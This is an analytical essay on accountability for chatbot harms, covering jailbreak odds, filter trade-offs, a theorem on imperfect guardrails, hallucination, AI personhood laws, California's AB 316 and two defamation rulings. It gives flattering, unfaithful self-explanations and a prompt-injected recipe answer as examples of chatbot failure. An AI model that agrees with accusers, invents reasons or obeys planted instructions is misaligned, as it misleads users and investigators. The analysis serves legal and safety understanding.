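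The government has not published its side, so this account comes mostly from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in calling the problem small. Still, its wider argument deserves attention: if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic proposes to grade a jailbreak by four measures: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how little skill it needs, and how easily people can find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scheme. It was designed around cyberattacks, and the first measure in particular suits other harms badly, since a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user gives him no new capability.

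### One success in a thousand tries

Suppose that a safeguard holds 999 times out of 1,000, and that each try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a single try has a 0.1% chance of bypassing a safeguard, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This holds whether one person tries 1,000 times or 1,000 people try once each, so a company with millions of users should expect that someone will succeed. OpenAI also counts repeated attempts in its hardest jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Tests of planted instructions show the same effect. In one benchmark, an attack on Astra had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

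Real tries aren't independent, so someone who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and someone who repeats a hopeless approach will do worse. The formula is still useful for comparing precautions. Making the safeguard ten times stronger, so that one try in 10,000 succeeds, cuts the chance over 1,000 tries to about 10%. Leaving the safeguard alone and closing the account after 20 suspicious attempts cuts it to 2%. The second measure is often much cheaper, but it fails if the person can open new accounts, since 50 accounts with 20 tries each bring the chance back to 63%. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got round her ban by opening a new account.

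Stricter filters also block innocent people. Take a service with 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter that misses 0.1% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it stops practically all of the 100 harmful requests. It also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones:

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About 99% of the people the filter blocks have done nothing wrong. If a developer tightened the filter and the false alarm rate rose to 1%, it would block about 100,000 harmless requests a day. Some would be trivial, but others might come from a nurse asking about an overdose or a parent asking about grooming.

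When harmful requests are rare and harmless lookalikes are common, as with questions about medicine, a strict filter blocks many legitimate requests. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to defend for this reason. This difference may be a good answer if a court asks why a chatbot had tighter safeguards on biological weapons than on painkillers.

### When a perfect filter can exist

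Companies sometimes say that perfect safeguards are impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint from November, states one version of that claim mathematically. It treats a filter as a program that reads a prompt and an answer and either blocks or passes the answer. A policy is the set of forbidden answers, and a filter is perfect, or "exact", if it blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. Meeting either requirement alone is trivial. For example, a filter that blocks everything never passes a forbidden answer.

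According to one theorem, a perfect filter exists for an idealised chatbot that could produce any finite text if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly report whether the policy forbids it.

Half of the proof is immediate, since an algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose a perfect filter exists. Given any text, one can go through all combinations of prompts and the model's random choices until one produces that text. The search must end, because the chatbot can produce every text. The filter then gives a correct verdict on the text. The search and the filter together therefore decide the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have a perfect filter.

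Every filter for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter made only a finite number of mistakes, a programmer could correct each one and have an algorithm that applies the policy correctly to every text, but no such algorithm exists.

This result applies only to some policies. A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can scan for them. A policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, which follows from Kurt Gödel's work in logic. A policy that forbids programs that would do harm when run is also undecidable. Such a program might first run another program and do harm only if that one finishes. A perfect filter would have to work out whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

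The theorem is less relevant to the chatbots people use. Their answers have a maximum length, so the number of possible answers is enormous but finite, and a list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter. Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy no single method can construct that filter for every length limit, but a particular chatbot could still have one. Their result about harmful instructions assumes a reader who carries out every instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't cover persuading people.

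The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate. For any rate above zero, say 0.1%, some finite list of answers covers more than 99.9% of what a chatbot will produce in ordinary use. A filter that passes only the permitted answers on that list will never pass a forbidden answer and will wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of answers. A very good filter is therefore logically possible for every policy, but it is difficult to build because somebody has to sort the list correctly.

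Low average error can still be expensive if attackers choose the inputs. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is an attacker's chance of success, and λ is the minimum cost of a success. In the service above, attackers send one request in 100,000 and succeed once in 1,000 tries. If each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least one cent per request, or $100,000 a day across 10 million requests. A company can use such an estimate to decide what a better safeguard is worth, and a claimant can ask whether the company ever made one.

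Controlling what a chatbot does can be easier than controlling what it writes. A program that checks every action before it happens, and can stop it, can enforce a list of forbidden actions perfectly. For example, a shop could let its chatbot discuss refunds freely but block any refund above £50 unless a member of staff approves it. The impossibility theorem is no defence when a harmful action could have been blocked this easily. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of text state the error rate they tolerate and the kind of use and attacker it applies to. They also argue that invoking impossibility to escape responsibility is a moral failure, though they present this as an ethical view, not a consequence of the mathematics.

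### Why some false answers persist

Chatbots can hallucinate even when no one tries to bypass their safeguards. If a recipe chatbot answers one in 1,000 allergy questions wrongly, and 1,000 customers each ask one question, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer.

The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derived applies to a model fresh from pre-training. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite another result, that any language model a computer can run must hallucinate on some inputs, whatever its design, data or size. Like the theorem on filters, this result doesn't establish how often models hallucinate. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a lasting feature of the technology, which organisations have to manage and which is worthwhile to manage.

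No single figure describes how often today's chatbots hallucinate. Chaturvedi and colleagues declined to pool the studies they reviewed because these used incompatible definitions, questions and subjects. The SimpleQA error rates came from older models and are not a guide to how often a chatbot will give a customer the wrong opening hours.

OpenAI's test for GPT-6 Astra is closer to real use but harder to turn into an overall error rate. The company reran anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, then checked whether the new answers contained any errors and whether they repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates in the test will be far higher than in ordinary use because the sample consists of conversations that had already gone wrong. Another test gave the models a task that normally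 needs a web search, but with a broken search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. A deployer whose chatbot depends on looking things up should run the same test on its own system.

Subject-specific tests are usually more informative than general ones. On HealthBench Professional, which assesses answers for use by clinicians, Astra's length-adjusted score was 64.7 out of 100, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score measures the overall quality of answers and can't be converted into a share of false statements. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the original runs. Such mistakes are a good reason to ask a company for its test set-up as well as its results.

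A deployer can do a lot to reduce errors without waiting for a better model. It can restrict the chatbot to questions it has tested, connect it to current documents, check the answers against them, and send allergy or dosage questions to a person. Each of these measures makes the chatbot less convenient. For rare but serious errors, sending the question to a person is often the only measure a business can rely on, provided that person has the time and information to check.

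### Judging a failure that everyone expected

Developers can fairly argue that nobody can prevent every harmful answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both said so publicly before any particular injury, and independent testers agree. A filter strict enough to stop nearly all harmful answers would turn away many people with legitimate questions. Refusals can also do harm, because a blocked answer may have contained a warning that someone needed.

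The same evidence can also count against developers. A company that has said some jailbreaks will succeed can't claim to be surprised when one does, and courts may treat a known weakness as a reason to expect more care. The Institute's finding that strong safeguards come mainly from effort is especially awkward for a developer that made little effort. If two companies sell similar products and one model costs more than a hundred times as much to break, the developer of the weaker model can't blame the limits of the technology for the whole difference.

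These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a particular failure may have been preventable even if some failures are inevitable. Suppose a user gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot by asking plainly on the first attempt, or by using a jailbreak that has been public for a year. A competent developer would have tested for both. If an expert instead spends seven hours inventing a new attack on a well-defended model, the developer has a strong argument that its filter could not have stopped it. But an attack that long may leave many refused requests in one account, and a company that recorded those requests and ignored them has a separate failure to explain.

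The most important evidence is therefore how long the weakness had been known and to whom, how much effort and skill the user needed, whether comparable chatbots resisted the same request at the time, and how many legitimate requests a fix would have blocked. A company's average scores on its own tests reveal little about any of these. A developer's records of reported jailbreaks, with the dates on which it received and fixed them, show directly how long it had known about a weakness.

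A deployer such as the recipe company can't run thousands of hours of attacks on a model it rents, and shouldn't be expected to. It can be expected to choose a model with published test results, keep the developer's filters on, and limit what the chatbot can do. If it instead downloads an open model and runs it without filters, it takes on work the developer would otherwise have done, and an injured customer can reasonably ask whether the company did any of that work.

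## Whether the chatbot itself can be accountable

People who get a bad answer from a chatbot often say that it lied to them, as though it were a party to the dispute. Air Canada once told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. An accountable party has to understand the charge, since both explanation and penalty depend on that understanding. It also has to give reasons that explain the act and have something to lose if those reasons are bad. *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, describes moral responsibility in similar terms. A responsible person can explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a fair target for resentment and praise. In either case, she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.

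### Testing a chatbot against the conditions

A chatbot can restate an accusation accurately and name the rule that its answer broke. Philosophers have long disputed whether this amounts to understanding, but a tribunal would first face the practical problem of deciding what the defendant is. The model that told Mara her sauce was free of nuts may have been answering thousands of other people at the same time, for other companies and under other system prompts. A new conversation with the same model usually contains no record of hers, and the developer may since have replaced the model.

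Chatbots tend to agree with the person they are talking to, so an apology from one is poor evidence that it made the mistake. An investigator can check for this tendency by accusing the chatbot of an error it did not make, which a defendant who understood the charge could reject.

The demand for reasons causes more trouble, because a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is more generated text. When Mara asks why it called the sauce safe, the software samples a reply from

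P(explanation | conversation so far, "Why did you say that?")

which is the procedure that produced the false answer. Nothing in it requires the explanation to match the cause. The chatbot might write that pepper sauces rarely contain nuts, which sounds reasonable and leaves out the planted line that raised the rate of false answers from 2% to 32% in the replays. The explanation can also be right, since the model processes the earlier conversation again when it generates one. An investigator can treat it as a lead to check against the logs. A model's working notes are somewhat better evidence, but they too can omit what influenced the result.

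People also give wrong reasons for what they did, and nobody can look inside their heads. Matthias notes that we infer what other people believe by watching and questioning them, much as engineers learn what a neural network contains by testing it. But an employee under questioning usually remembers the event and risks something by lying. Engineers have also learned to look inside networks, which Matthias thought impossible in 2004. According to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Anthropic researchers found emotion-like structures inside a model in April 2026 that they say drive its behaviour. They cautioned that the finding does not show whether the model feels anything. If such methods ever explain a particular harmful answer, the explanation will come from the company's researchers, and a court could question them rather than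 the chatbot.

A chatbot has no money, job or liberty to lose. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, which may prevent a repeat, but this is a repair, like recalling a car with faulty brakes. Punishment in the usual sense requires someone who minds it. Rost writes that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade, so the answer to this part of the test may change. Even if a chatbot had inner experience, compensation would be a problem. If a court ordered the recipe chatbot to pay Jonas's hospital bill, the money would have to come from the company.

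### Whom users blame

Some users blame the model itself. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a neutral answer and an answer that used a manipulative tactic, such as exaggerated agreement or an intrusion into the user's privacy. They then asked who was responsible for the manipulation. Participants named the companies and developers, the model, and the users, and often described responsibility as shared or unclear. The sample is too small to show how common each view is. The scenarios also involved no injury, so someone who has lost money or a relative may judge differently.

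Earlier research that Shi and colleagues review suggests why people blame the model. People credit even very simple programs with understanding when the wording seems human, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. Human-like voices and first-person phrasing also make people rate answers with the same facts as more accurate and less risky. Developers and deployers choose that phrasing, and they may benefit if it leads an injured customer to get angry at the chatbot instead of at them. A business should treat a complaint about "the bot" as a complaint about the business. Users who blame themselves may never complain, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

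### Why journals refuse chatbots as authors

Scholarly publishers had to decide in early 2023 whether a chatbot could be an author, after several papers and preprints had listed ChatGPT as one. The decision bears on accountability because authorship carries duties as well as credit. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects every author to have made a substantial contribution, helped to write or revise the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work. A chatbot can do much of the drafting, but its agreement to be accountable would mean nothing.

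In January 2023 the journal *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors must be accountable for their work. *Science* also refused, and it banned generated text until November, when it began requiring disclosure instead. In February the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, added that a tool with no legal standing cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. In May the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a rule against listing chatbots as authors to its recommendations.

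Journals still hold that a chatbot cannot be an author. The human authors must disclose how they used one, and they answer for everything in the paper, including passages the chatbot drafted. Journals differ on the details of disclosure, and some exempt light copy-editing. Editors could reach this rule without a theory of machine minds because they only needed someone who would reply if a reader found an error two years later. The rule works well partly because every paper has a human who wants the credit and accepts responsibility in return. It is harder to apply when a recipe app puts someone in hospital, because nobody wants credit for that output.

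### The responsibility gap

If a chatbot cannot answer for its output, perhaps nobody can, as Matthias argued for learning machines in general. People are responsible only for what they control, and with an ordinary machine it is fairly clear who has control. The maker decides how the machine should behave, then passes control to the user through the operating manual. In his example, a man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

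Matthias considers a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and loses a great deal of money. The operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer did not write the rule the lift was following, because the lift developed it after installation, and a machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either of them. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, so he expects more and more harms for which no one is responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

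Part of this describes chatbots well. Nobody at the developer writes the false sentence, and a neural network does not store its knowledge as a list that someone could read and correct. But the lift keeps learning in the building, while the model behind a chatbot usually stays fixed between updates. The developer can therefore run thousands of tests before release on the same model that customers will use, and people decide when to change it.

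The main reply to Matthias is that control over the risk is enough for responsibility, whereas he requires control over each output. He anticipates this in a footnote, where he says that a statistic about how well 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against an error and so does not help to assign responsibility. But a company that lets its chatbot answer allergy questions, knowing it gets 2% of them wrong, has chosen to expose customers to that risk. Matthias nearly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

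Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has developed the reply into a method. According to *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* in The Brighter Side of News, he traces a harm back through the objective that people set for the system, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the care that companies took after release. In his view, a company is not excused from responsibility for known kinds of failure just because it cannot predict every output. In Mara's case, the method leads quickly to the recipe company's decision to let the app read any website without checking what came back. The method is a proposal, and it includes no formula for weighing one party's choice against another's.

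Another reply is that whoever earns money from a chatbot can also pay for its errors, whether or not anyone deserves blame. Suppose a recipe app answers 10,000 allergy questions a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and that one wrong answer in 100 leads to an illness costing £20,000. The expected cost is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × £20,000 = £2,000 a month

or 20p a question. The company can insure against that, raise its price, or send allergy questions to a person if the service isn't worth the money. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways in which society shares the cost of blameless accidents. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, however, and a good deal of the gap disappears when one separates them, because the law can make a company pay without finding that anyone behaved badly.

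Money does not replace an explanation, and Jonas may want both. If every company took reasonable care and a rare error still reached him, there may be nobody who deserves blame. Other gaps in accountability are easier to fix. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that organisations routinely put language models into use without naming anyone accountable for them. A company can fix that by appointing someone before launch.

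### The case for legal personhood and its critics

A legal person can hold rights and owe duties without having a mind. Companies are legal persons, and in November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to a river. A company has no more feelings than a chatbot, but it owns property, keeps its identity for years, and has officers whom a court can order to explain themselves. A legislature could give a chatbot some of these things. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, reports that supporters expect personhood to fill gaps in accountability and encourage responsible innovation. An injured customer could sue the chatbot without having to work out which company in a long chain was at fault.

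In 2017, a European Parliament resolution on robots suggested a form of "electronic personhood", as *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) recounts. Two EU advisory bodies opposed it. According to *Operational Agency*, one called a separate status for robots "not appropriate", and the other recommended in 2019 that liability fall on existing people and organisations. Critics chiefly fear that companies would use the artificial person to avoid liability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that injured people could end up suing a defendant with no assets, and that companies would lose much of their reason to make AI safe.

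A worked example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the recipe company turns its chatbot into a legal person and gives it £100,000. A safety measure costing £50,000 would cut the chance of a £2 million injury from 10% to 2%. If the company is liable for the injury, the measure reduces its expected losses by

0.08 × £2,000,000 = £160,000

and is clearly worth buying. If only the chatbot is liable, the company can lose no more than the £100,000, and the measure saves it

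0.08 × £100,000 = £8,000

so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. The injured person would recover 5% of the loss.

Compulsory insurance could repair this, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* acknowledges, though it expects such safeguards to require substantial changes to existing law. If a policy covered the full £2 million and the insurer charged according to risk, the company would again save money by buying the safety measure. But the company would be paying the premium, and a legislature could simply require the company to insure itself. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that company law could already provide a structure for an AI system, with open limits on liability, and keep humans accountable. It also criticizes the use of an older precedent, the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and that worked somewhat like a limited company, suggesting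 that laws that grew out of slavery are a poor foundation for the case.

For today's chatbots, the critics of legal personhood have the stronger argument, because rules about companies can solve the same problems more easily. That could change for systems with interests of their own, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* takes personhood more seriously for some future systems.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. Utah's law, *HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, forbids government bodies to grant it. Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 that excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. According to Straight Arrow News'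 *States rush to deny AI personhood*, its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and he wanted to stop companies shifting the blame for accidents onto the AI.

Rost objects in The Regulatory Review that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering them if the science changes. He suggests that a ten-year limit would protect the public just as well in the meantime. His objection is strongest against bills such as Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare AI systems nonsentient as well as deny them personhood, because legislators can decide who pays for an injury without ruling on what a machine can feel. A law that only denies personhood rules out the chatbot as a defendant but does not establish which of the other possible defendants is liable.

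### California's AB 316

An IBM training manual from 1979 stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. California has accepted the premise, but it lets computers make decisions and holds people accountable for them. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that this wording covers the whole supply chain, from the developer of the model to the business that offers it to customers, even if that business knows little about how the model works.

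California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with the argument the law now bars, and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the text on 2 September 2025 to make clear which defences remain. A defendant can still dispute causation (whether the output led to the injury) and foreseeability (whether a careful company should have expected such a harm), and can argue comparative fault (that someone else shares the blame). The person suing must still prove every part of the claim.

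If Jonas sued the recipe company in California, its likely arguments would fare as follows.

| The company's argument | Effect of AB 316 | Evidence that matters |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot decided by itself to vouch for the sauce | Bars it | None |
| Jonas fell ill from another dish | Permits it, on causation | Medical records |
| Nobody could have expected a planted instruction | Permits it, on foreseeability | Published warnings about prompt injection; the company's own tests |
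| The sauce maker planted the line, and Mara did not read the label | Permits it, on comparative fault | The saved copy of the page; the jar |

The foreseeability argument is permitted, but it looks weak here because security specialists had been warning about prompt injection for years.

The hardest cases will be those where a company says that nobody could have predicted what its chatbot did. If the company means that the chatbot is at fault, AB 316 bars the argument. If it means that a careful company would not have foreseen the harm, the argument is allowed, and the same test results might support both versions. To tell them apart, a judge can look at whether the argument depends on what people at the company knew and did. If it would work equally well for a company that had tested nothing, it is probably the forbidden defence. A defendant might also ask a jury to assign a percentage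 of fault to the chatbot, since the statute preserves evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". That would be difficult to reconcile with the ban, but the statute does not expressly address it.

AB 316 covers civil claims in one state. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a federal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, aimed at AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), businesses that run agents and the people who build them could face civil and criminal liability if the agents hack into other systems.

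Courts elsewhere can reach a similar result without a new statute. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, argue that judges already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises their proposal for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. A court would consider how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design invited trust, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where people used it. The court would then attribute the intent to a person or company, not to the AI. The five factors are not yet a recognised legal test, and a court that applied them would still have to choose between the developer, the deployer and the user.

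## False statements about people and companies

When a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, that person's usual remedy is a defamation claim against the company that runs it. The tests in defamation law were developed for human speakers who choose their words. Judges have started applying them to generated text, and the two most discussed rulings reached opposite results. In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over an invented accusation of embezzlement. In May 2026 a court in Munich barred Google from repeating invented claims about two publishers.

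### The tests for harm to reputation

Suppose the recipe chatbot tells a cook that a nearby restaurant, the Anchor, closed last year because of rats, when it has never closed and never had any. If the owner sues, the court will have five questions to settle:

- Is the output a statement of fact? Evidence can disprove a closure, but it can't disprove "the Anchor is overrated", which is an opinion. Context counts too, since a cook who had asked for a comic sketch would not believe in the rats.
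- Whose statement is it? The app company, the developer and any website that the chatbot searched are all candidates.
- Did anyone other than the owner receive it? One reader is enough in principle. An owner who asks about her own restaurant and reads the answer alone has no publication to sue over.
- Was the company at fault? In the United States an ordinary claimant usually has to prove at least carelessness. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
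- Did the statement do damage? English law requires serious harm to reputation, while American courts sometimes presume damage without proof.

Chatbots make publication and damage unusually hard to measure, because each answer normally goes to one user and the next user may get different text. The owner of the Anchor may know of only one person who read about the rats, while the records of any others are in the company's logs. English courts would also have to decide who counts as the publisher of a generated statement, which the media law blog Inforrm describes as one of the most difficult questions in the area.

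### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio programmes about gun rights and is a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023 the Foundation sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com and was on the Foundation's board at the time, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint.

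OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the company's own account of the evidence, describes two conversations that day. In the first, Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. In the second, he gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied within a second that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually generated a summary in which the Foundation was suing Walters, not Ferguson, for defrauding it and embezzling its funds.

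Riehl had many reasons to doubt the claim. He had read the Foundation's press release, had the real complaint, and had known Walters for more than a decade. ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before. A line below the text box warned that it might produce inaccurate information about people, and the version he used had limited knowledge of anything after 2021. According to the ABA Journal, he found in about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it. Riehl and Walters later tried to make ChatGPT repeat the error, and OpenAI stated in its brief that there is no evidence it ever did.

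OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output does not count as publication. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an article by the American law firm Haynes Boone, reports that the court refused without explanation, so the case offers no reasoning on that point. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She decided against Walters on meaning, fault and damage, any one of which would have ended his claim.

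Georgia courts judge a statement's meaning by whether readers could have "reasonably understood" it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's case note, explains that Cason applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. That reader would not have taken the summary as fact without checking it, because he had seen the general warnings, had just read that ChatGPT could not open the link, and knew from experience that it made things up. Riehl's own disbelief supported the same conclusion.

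Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew the chatbot would generate falsehoods. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, making a developer liable for every error however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut the company's expert witness, who described its efforts against hallucination as industry-leading. Cason also treated Walters as a public figure, because his programme draws 1.2 million listeners every quarter of an hour, and found no actual malice.

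Walters conceded under questioning that he had suffered no damage. He could not recover punitive damages under Georgia law because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Presumed damages would have required actual malice, since the alleged embezzlement was a matter of public concern, and his concession ruled them out anyway.

The ruling on fault leaves later claimants more room than it seems to. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, though scathing about the lawsuit, notes that OpenAI is so large that it largely sets the industry standard a court judges it by. A better-prepared claimant could try to challenge that standard with evidence from competitors. If a rival model made up accusations a tenth as often when it could not open a document, OpenAI's expert would have to explain the difference.

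### Whether a warning can excuse any falsehood

The weight Cason gave to warnings worried people beyond the case. If a notice at the foot of the screen stops generated text from being a statement of fact, a developer could avoid all defamation liability by displaying one. People would not accept that argument from a newspaper that printed "may contain errors" on every page. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog remarks that defamation lawsuits over AI output would be pointless if disclaimers were enough to defeat them. Before the ruling, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had predicted that a win for OpenAI might make it futile to sue AI companies for defamation, especially for public figures.

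AEI later defended the outcome, arguing that it rewards companies for being open about their products' faults. That is a fair point, since a developer that hid its error rate would otherwise be better off in court. But it doesn't explain why the harm from the remaining errors should fall on the person they are about, who may never have seen the warning. Terms that make users responsible for what they do with output don't bind that person either. In defamation, a warning works only by making the reader less likely to believe the words.

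Most general warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes do little to stop readers from believing a particular false statement. If a chatbot gets one statement in 50 wrong and its user knows this, the user still has reason to think that any given statement is 98% likely to be true. An employer who reads that a job applicant has a conviction for theft may well choose someone else. An accusation against a little-known person is probably much less likely to be true than the chatbot's other statements, but a warning that applies equally to every answer gives the reader no way to know that.

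The better reply to the critics is that Cason relied on more than the footnote. Riehl had the document he asked ChatGPT to summarise, and ChatGPT had told him in the same conversation that it could not read it. The ruling gives little guidance on cases without those two facts, where a stranger asks an ordinary question and gets a confident answer. Inforrm doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers as much weight once people rely more on chatbots. As a Georgia trial court decision, the ruling also does not bind courts in other states.

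### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear with the search results. In January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests to people who type the shop's name. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent name changes. The overview for a second search six days later also included the claim that the shop sent invoices based on phone calls that never took place.

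The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction the publishing house and its subsidiary had requested.

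Most of the case depended on whether the statement was Google's own or a third party's. German law lets people demand, without proving fault, that someone stop infringing their rights. It distinguishes direct infringers, whose own conduct causes the harm, from indirect infringers, who only contribute to harm caused by someone else. Ordinary search engines count as indirect infringers and have to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. Google argued that an overview is just another way of displaying what third parties have written.

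The judges disagreed. An overview presents its findings in its own words, with its own headings and advice. More importantly, this one contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The first source listed was a law firm's article that warned about a different company and never mentioned the publishers. The court attributed the text to Google because Google introduced the system and only Google can influence its algorithms.

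Google relied on a 2018 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not require search engines to check pages in advance, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges accepted this reasoning for lists of links but not for overviews, which people can do without. Google cannot investigate every website it indexes, but it can compare its own summary with the pages the summary cites. The judges also considered that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, the publishers would also be unable to make it act on a falsehood that took some work to expose.

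Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. A similar argument succeeded in Georgia. The Munich court rejected Google's argument by drawing on German press law, under which a newspaper can be liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article corrects it. The overview also made sense on its own and had no sign that it might be unreliable, so most users had no reason to look further. The judges added that an overview would be of little use if users had to check every link.

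The judges treated "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion. German law protects opinions even when they are unreasonable, but the judges ruled against Google on this one because it rested on an invented connection to other companies. They also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because an algorithm had produced the text and it expressed nobody's conviction. Google had to show that the factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation were probably true, and anonymous complaints on review sites were not enough. The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved that they worked with a certain debt collector, a claim the judges thought too mild to shift the burden of proof to Google, and they had objected to a sentence that appeared in neither overview.

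By the time of the hearing, Google's system was generating a different text that warned users not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had not signed a binding undertaking and could not rule out that the old claims would return. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The order is not limited to Germany and awards the publishers no compensation.

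The order is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital, a German business site. In Germany, preliminary injunction cases cannot be appealed beyond the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice would hear the dispute only if the parties also fought a full lawsuit.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The two courts faced very different evidence and had to apply different law.

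| | Walters v. OpenAI | The publishers v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | One journalist who did not believe it | Anyone who searched for the shop and "scam" |
| Signs of unreliability | Standing warnings; a reply that ChatGPT could not open the link | None in the text, which began with "Yes" |
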